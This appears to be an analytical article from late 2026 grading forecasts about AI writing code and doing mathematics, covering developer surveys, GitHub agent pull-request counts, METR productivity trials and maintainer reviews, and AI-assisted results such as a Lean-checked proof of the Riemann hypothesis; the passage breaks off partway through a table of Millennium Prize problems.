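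Surveys of developers are somewhat better evidence. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked developers what share of the code they contributed in 2025 was generated or significantly assisted by AI. The 979 who answered gave an average of 42%, EconoTimes reports. The survey included only people who had used AI at work in the previous year, which excluded the developers most likely to answer zero. "Significantly assisted" also includes code that a person mostly wrote. Both choices raise the average, which is still less than half of what Amodei forecast. The respondents expected the share to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

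Managers gave higher estimates in a survey for the software company New Relic, where 67% of 200 American technology managers thought AI generated or significantly reworked 51% to 75% of their organisation's weekly code. They worked at larger companies that already used AI for software, and they were estimating other people's work. EconoTimes warns against averaging such figures because they cover different people and use different definitions, and concludes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, examined code directly and attributed about 29% of American programmers' Python functions to AI, with lower shares in other countries. It came out in January 2026, and its data are presumably older.

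The largest count comes from GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored and developed. *Octoverse* (2026) is the company's annual report on activity there. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

This is a share of proposed changes, and it can't be converted into a share of lines. A person may reject an agent's draft or rewrite it before merging. A person may also open a pull request full of code that an AI wrote in their editor, which GitHub would not count as an agent's. GitHub detects only agents that leave a trace, so it treats the figure as a minimum. Agents' pull requests were more likely than others to change several files (87% against 79%), so they don't seem to be mainly trivial corrections.

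The total number of pull requests also grew quickly. The 110 million with a detected agent in September were about six times the number in March, or about 18 million. Dividing by the shares gives roughly 108 million pull requests of all kinds in March and up to 275 million in September. On these figures, pull requests without a detected agent also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though some of that increase is probably the work of agents that GitHub failed to detect.

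Outsiders who look only at public projects find much lower shares. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked a million open-source projects and found that the share of pull requests listing an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Amplifying (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests around 1 December 2026 and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. The sampling error is about two percentage points, too small to explain the gap from GitHub's 40%.

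The difference may arise because GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects, as EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) points out, while outsiders have to rely on marks that agents leave in public. Companies do most of their work in private projects. Neither approach gives a reason to think that AI was writing 90% of the world's code in late 2026, let alone in September 2025.

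### Grading the forecast

| Whose code | Best evidence | Result against the September 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Some Anthropic teams at around 90% by October 2025 | Met, on time or about a month late |
| All of Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Probably closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025; leaders saying 90% or more by June 2026 | Met, somewhere between one and nine months late |
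| All of Anthropic, merged code only | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Open; the published share was still short eight months after the deadline |
| The large AI companies | Google at about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026 | Open; Google was still short after seven months |
| All software | An average of 42% among AI-using developers for 2025; agents starting just over 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 | Missed, and still open a year later |

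If "the code" means code in general, which is the plainest reading, Amodei was wrong by a wide margin. Under Redwood's more generous reading, that he meant code at Anthropic, he was still late. AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025. If that share reached 90%, the top of the spokesperson's range for January 2026, by that month, he was about four months late. If the May figure is taken at face value, he was more than eight months late.

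He was right that the share of code written by AI would rise very fast. At Anthropic it went from low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months, which few people who thought "90%" was absurd in March 2025 would have expected. He met his date only if his prediction is taken to be about a single team, and nobody would have understood it that way at the time.

The second part of the forecast, that AI might be writing essentially all code by March 2026, came true for individuals such as Cherny but not for Anthropic as a whole. The company put AI's share at 70% to 90% of its code in January and over 80% of its merged code in May.

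### Other dated forecasts about coding

In November 2024, Amodei guessed that models would score at least 90% on real-world programming tasks by around September 2025. Anthropic reports that in two years models went from low single digits to the practical ceiling of SWE-bench, a standard test that gives a model a real bug report and runs the project's own tests on its fix. Counting from the 3% Amodei gave for January 2024, models would have reached that ceiling around the beginning of 2026, a few months after his date.

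Douglas's prediction that by May 2026 agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer held up better. Anthropic cites METR, a nonprofit that estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. In March 2025 the best Claude model could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. That is longer than a working day, and it happened before May 2026. But a junior engineer is expected to succeed more than half the time, so the prediction came true only by a lenient standard.

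In February 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in Tokyo that an internal model ranked about 50th in the world among competitive programmers, and that OpenAI might have the top one by the end of the year. In July, an OpenAI system came second to a human, Przemysław Dębiak, in a contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In September, another OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. The ICPC is separate from the individual rankings Altman was talking about, but I would still count his forecast as met, about three months early. Competitive programming was also the easiest to check of the tasks these leaders put dates on, because contest problems come with hidden tests.

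Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. There is no agreed test for this, but Anthropic's description of how its own engineers advance suggests one. Beginners carry out tasks specified by others, while more experienced engineers receive a goal and work out the approach themselves. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, which was too low for a mid-level engineer. If 76% is high enough, the forecast came true about five months late. This assessment is rough because another Claude model judged the sessions and Zuckerberg was talking mainly about Meta.

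In January 2026, Cherny expected most of the industry to reach shares like Anthropic's "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. Google's 75% in April comes fairly close, but Sonar's respondents expected an average of only 55% for the whole year. In February he went further, saying that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026 (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). Less than a month remains, and that forecast looks certain to fail if it means the whole industry. Anthropic was still describing the work of its engineers in June.

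Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the longest-range of these forecasts, saying in spring 2025 that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, or by 2030. Anthropic and Google could plausibly reach 95% years early, since both had passed 70% by the spring of 2026. For software as a whole, Sonar's respondents expected 65% in 2027, which would leave 30 points to gain in about three years.

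## How much of a software engineer's work can AI now do?

In February 2026, Amodei described to Patel a series of steps that begins with AI writing 90% of the lines of code and ends with a 90% fall in demand for engineers. He said AI was moving through them "super fast".

In the same interview, Amodei forecast that models would do end-to-end coding in one or two years, which means between February 2027 and February 2028. The forecast is about what models can do, so it could come true while most companies were still working much as before. He expected large companies to adopt a tool like Claude Code months later than startups, because they have to take it through legal and security checks and may have to rewrite old software to work with it. His bolder Davos forecast was that models might soon do most or all of what engineers do, and the period he gave for it ends in January 2027.

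| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of lines | Reached by some teams and perhaps by Anthropic as a whole, but not by software in general |
| AI writes all lines | Reached by some individual engineers |
| AI does 90% of end-to-end tasks | No public evidence that any company is there |
| AI does all of today's tasks | Not reached; people still make most decisions about what to build |
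| 90% less demand for engineers | No sign of it in the best study, whose data end in March 2026 |

Nobody publishes the share of whole tasks that AI completes, so the evidence on the middle steps is indirect.

### Choosing the work and carrying it out

Task length is less of an obstacle than it was. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was about as much as METR could measure. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

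Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the decisions in it and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

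Someone building a product usually wants to choose its features, however capable the assistant, so the 70% does not measure what Claude is unable to do. But the results also depended on what the person knew. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task. A session counted only if the model reading it judged that the person got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests.

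By this measure, people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of their sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%. The much higher 76% that Anthropic reported for its own engineers' most open-ended tasks did not require hard evidence of success. In sessions that produced code, people in both groups at least partly succeeded almost 90% of the time. Some of the sessions that met only this looser measure were partial failures, and others probably went well without leaving proof in the transcript.

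Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by having models suggest the next step at points in its researchers' own sessions. Another Claude model, which was shown how each session ended, compared these suggestions with the researchers' choices. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, it rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

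### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

For a long time the standard measure of AI's ability in software was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had screened for unfair tests. The benchmark is easy to run because it grades solutions with each project's own tests, but a project's maintainers do more than run tests before they accept a change.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much reviewers disagree, so METR measured the models against that rate instead of 100%. Even so, the maintainers would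 have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the automatic grader did.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the program or did not fix the reported bug, although every test passed. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and later models may well do better. On the other hand, these were small jobs, in which the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

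Tests can also fail correct work, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the bug report never gave. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured the progress of the most advanced models, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). METR's maintainers found that tests rejected correct solutions for only one of the 27 issues they checked for this, but with so small a sample the true rate could be close to one in five.

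Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that judges code by whether open-source maintainers would merge it. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took it as established that models can write correct code and asked whether they can write good code. Experienced maintainers wrote the criteria. Cognition made the test harder in October with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in the previous version, and its tasks include security patches and work on speed.

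Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 42.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%, although it had been only seven points behind Opus on the previous version of the benchmark. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Cognition adds up weighted points for each criterion and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential one. The average therefore mixes complete successes with partial ones, and is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

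Cognition says that models have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unwritten limits and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. It is also hard to write tests for these skills. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result outside software. None of the six models tried on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI met the institute's standard for an employee.

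Amodei's Davos forecast that models would do all of an engineer's work is therefore very unlikely to come true by January 2027. One could still argue that they will do most of it by then, if one counts tasks and ignores who chose them. His February forecast has between two and fourteen months left.

### Measuring whether developers are faster

AI can write much of an engineer's code without the engineer finishing sooner. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most an hour or two long. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

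That trial tested the tools of early 2025, which are now well out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone do not rule out that AI had no effect.

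METR considers even these results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI but would take 20 without it, so the trial missed those savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but its data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

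Other methods give higher numbers but have different faults. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined seven technical staff's Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that they saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. The paper treats this as an upper limit and argues that the true productivity gain was substantially lower, since doing some tasks ten times faster doesn't make people produce ten times as much value. In May 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. The first trial is a good reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

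METR's latest study design gives every participant the same task, so developers can't withhold tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without either. Its task is also very easy to check, because anyone can time the script.

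The same limitation applies to METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found progress at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR (2026) also judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

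### Why eight times the code is not eight times the output

Anthropic says that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024, but that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Suppose an engineer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and four on other work, such as talking to users, planning and reviewing colleagues' code. If AI makes writing code eight times faster, the coding takes half an hour. The same day's work then takes four and a half hours, so the engineer can get about 1.8 times as much done in a day. Even if writing code took no time at all, the engineer would get only twice as much done, because the other work would still take four hours.

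In that example the engineer writes only 1.8 times as many lines, since each finished piece of work needs as much code as before. Anthropic's engineers are merging eight times as many, so they must be producing far more code for each hour of other work. Some of it is useful work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

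In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much the eightfold increase in code would raise output. He used the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economics formula in which each extra unit of code adds less than the one before. If coding was half the job, output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5. With eight times the code and no change in the other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa also tried formulas in which code can replace other work more or less easily, and over a moderate range the result stayed within 3% of 2.8.

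The value of each line makes a much bigger difference. In METR's first trial, developers wrote around 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is that much longer for the same function, the increase in useful code is 8 / 1.83, or 4.4 times. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that the code could be 1.5 times as long and that around half of it could have very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code.

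| What the eightfold increase in lines consists of | Increase in useful code | Increase in output, if coding was half the job |
|---|---|---|
| Code as good as before, line for line | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| The same functions in 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Longer code, about half of it nearly worthless | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times. He doubts that longer code explains much of the growth, because lines per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. His calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 in the first row would become 3.2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Rush thought Kwa was concluding too much from a single measure.

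In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. All of these estimates are well above anything the randomised trials have measured, but they concern a company that builds the tools and was using some of the strongest models before anyone else.

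### Code review as the bottleneck

Ordinary software companies have gained far less. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams.

Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal approval, security checks and trials take longer in some than in others. Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it. They assumed that, without AI, the two groups would have changed in similar ways. If firms that were already speeding up tended to adopt first, the comparison would overstate AI's effect.

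AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, had small effects. Coding agents raised the number of lines that firms added by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The gain was probably larger for the engineers who used the tools, since a firm counted as an adopter even if only some of its engineers did. Anthropic's eightfold increase, or 700%, is far larger than these gains, so the company is a poor guide to other firms.

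Chen and Stratton then measured finished work by counting resolved tasks in Jira, a program many firms use to track tasks. Firms mark a task as resolved once its code is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved tasks rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so the researchers estimated how long each would take an engineer and found no change in the average.

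Code review accounts for the difference between the 30% and the 12%. After developers began using agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Agents can therefore slow a team by giving reviewers more code to read and code that needs more correction.

Data from CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests programs whenever someone changes them, show a similar pattern. O'Reilly's article reports that activity across 28 million of these automated runs rose 59%, while the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of its program, fell 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These figures cover teams with and without AI and can't show what caused the change, but they are consistent with people starting more code than they finish.

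Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck and now has Claude review every proposed change before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this tool on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, since its engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would have missed roughly two thirds of them. AI that does software work end to end would have to review code about as reliably as it writes it, and METR's experiment with maintainers suggests that passing tests will not be enough to train or measure that skill.

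### Programmers' jobs

Amodei told Patel that he expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually, but gave no date. Some companies have attributed layoffs to AI, and others have announced more hiring. Such announcements are weak evidence of AI's effects, because a company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs.

Chen and Stratton's comparison separates these causes better. Higher interest rates or a weak market for software should affect firms both with and without agents, so comparing the two groups should largely remove those effects. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For firms that adopted agents, the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff and of more than 13.8% in engineers.

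A 90% fall in engineering jobs is far outside these limits, but a 10% fall is not. The study could also miss some kinds of damage. If firms everywhere stopped hiring engineers because they expected AI to do the work soon, those with and without agents would shrink together, and the comparison would show no difference. The totals also would not change if firms replaced junior engineers with the same number of senior ones. The data end in March 2026, before the share of GitHub pull requests started by agents more than doubled.

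## What was predicted for mathematics, and what happened?

Company leaders gave dates for automating mathematics far less often than for automating code, and none of those who talked about checkability set a date for mathematics alone. Interviewers mostly asked about jobs, and far more people write software for a living than prove theorems. Leaders and researchers probably made somewhat more forecasts than the few that follow, because remarks on social media are easy to miss.

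### Forecasts about mathematics

Amodei's forecast for mathematics was part of his definition of "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, as Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* reported. In January 2026, he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though possibly much further off, and that models were "beginning to make progress in solving unsolved mathematical problems".

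Christian Szegedy, a deep-learning researcher who worked at Google, made more specific predictions. Fortune (2026) reported that he was warning of a "supermathematician" about five years earlier. In 2024 he wrote on X that he had once expected a superhuman AI mathematician around 2029 and now expected one in 2026. Altman's nearest equivalent was in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. He did not mention mathematics there.

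Jacob Hilton gave no year for his prediction in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He was writing after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and he credited much of the progress to the fact that trainers can supervise mathematics automatically. But to get beyond human ability, a system needs a way to check solutions that people could not have produced, so a fixed set of problems written by people will run out. Hilton thought this might slow progress for a while, although he would not have bet on it.

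Hassabis gave no date either. He suggested at Davos that posing a question is much harder than answering one. If he is right, AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis long before it could come up with a conjecture as deep.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of them for 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later OpenAI and DeepMind each had a system that solved five problems, just enough for gold, within the contestants' time limit and without needing the problems translated. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced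 that their systems had earned full marks, AFP reported. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

The Olympiad can no longer measure further progress, and it never tested research, because its problems have known solutions that a strong pupil can find in a few hours. Before AI had made any major discovery, Nature reported that models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, although Google's internal models could already do better. The mathematician Daniel Litt told the magazine he was puzzled that AI had not already made big discoveries, since it knew a superhuman amount of mathematics and never got tired.

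In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs, unlike contest answers, are hard to judge without expert review. By May another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results on problems where nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade.

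The easiest result for an outsider to check came in July. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false, and thanked the Claude model Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. The conjecture, which dates to 1884, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. At every point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume nearby. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, other polynomials can undo the map, so two different points can never land in the same place.

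Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) prints the counterexample, which sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy is −3/2 and 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Similar arithmetic gives zero for the other coordinates. A reader can therefore check the answer by hand in a few minutes, though mathematicians had missed it for over a century.

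Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, noted as a drawback that one can check that the answer is right without learning why the conjecture fails.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. That rate would be low for a contest, but specialists had been stuck on these problems.

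OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, so people had to check more than half of the collection by reading proofs in ordinary prose.

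The Lean code does not always cover a paper's main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code in the release and found that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed the whole conjecture was proved.

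### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and a standard formula called the logarithmic integral gets that count wrong by about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error there cannot be more than about 1.1 million, and a similar limit applies however far one counts. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

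In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed. It improved a related result, but Scientific American wrote that the problem was "no closer to being solved". The proof came about three months later.

It began when Alpöge noticed an argument in OpenAI's published manuscripts of 6 October that he recognised as a weak form of Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis. That version involves counting points on curves over finite number systems instead of counting primes. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero at every point one wants to count. The polynomial should also have a high multiplicity at each point, in the way that x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counted with multiplicity, so if each point uses up ten of them, there can be at most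 100 points. A higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

Nobody knew what multiplicity should mean for whole numbers. Alpöge had an idea for avoiding this problem in a simplified setting, and directed the work towards a similar situation for the primes. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are constructions that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another kind. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so for primes up to a million it would have about a thousand. Alpöge singled this out as the line that would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

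He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the theory involved. The work took from 6 October to 16 November. This account of who did what comes from one participant, who relied partly on a timeline that Claude compiled. It suggests that Alpöge chose the direction and that Claude supplied much of the technical work and at least one of the central ideas.

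Alpöge posted only the Lean code and a four-page note instead of a paper. A prose version had run past 250,000 pages, and he called it "slop". Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the code had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

### What Lean settled and what people had to check

No person has read those 17 million lines. Lean's kernel checked the steps, and Lean users had to verify the rest, which took them about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that the code proves this statement and not some other, and that the proof is valid.

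A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for "natural numbers", the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak, as in the earlier example about multiples of four, is easier to miss.

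This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users maintain, already had a definition of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before anyone had a proof. Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The formal statements of other theorems are much harder to check. Xena mentions the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry. Understanding its statement requires around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. If an AI produced a Lean proof of that conjecture, experts might need far longer than a day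 to agree on what it had proved.

The community also had to rule out a faulty checker, since Lean had accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July. Volunteers ran the Riemann proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers checked an exported copy that contained only the raw proof, so that any malicious code in the files could not interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero".

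Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of its extension to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. All six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Alpöge had expected others to simplify the argument massively, and this version did so for the code.

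Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing an explanation with the help of three AI models. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for those.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered a million dollars for each of seven problems including this one, regards that as unfinished. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute welcomes the proof as a moment of "enormous historic significance" and says the path to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its rules require that a proof be published and then gain broad acceptance among mathematicians over at least two years. Alpöge has not yet published a written proof, so the prize cannot be awarded before the end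 of 2028.

### Matrix multiplication and invariant subspaces

Two more old questions were settled within the following two weeks. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when running a language model. The school method for multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2.

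On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier described in a separate post. For n = 1,000, the school method takes a billion steps, and 1,000^2.25 is about 5.6 million, though that figure leaves out a constant factor that may be so large that the faster method never becomes practical. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and the November proof showed that no method can do better. People can try out a fast method, but only a proof can show that nobody will ever find a faster one.

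The invariant subspace problem is about transformations of space. When a ball spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. In a complex space with any finite number of dimensions above one, every linear transformation has such a subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum mechanics, for every linear transformation that stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor.

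The answer is no. According to the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on 2 December, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation without one. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and proof checkers accepted a formal version. Unlike the Riemann proof, the paper is short enough for a mathematician to read in an afternoon.

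### Famous problems that remain open

The seven Clay problems are a convenient list of what is left. The table draws on Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) and a Taiwanese news report, 陳's *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (2026).

| Problem | What it asks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Whether a finite three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point must be a sphere, up to stretching | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–2003 without AI |
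| Riemann hypothesis | How irregular the primes can be | Proved in November 2026 |
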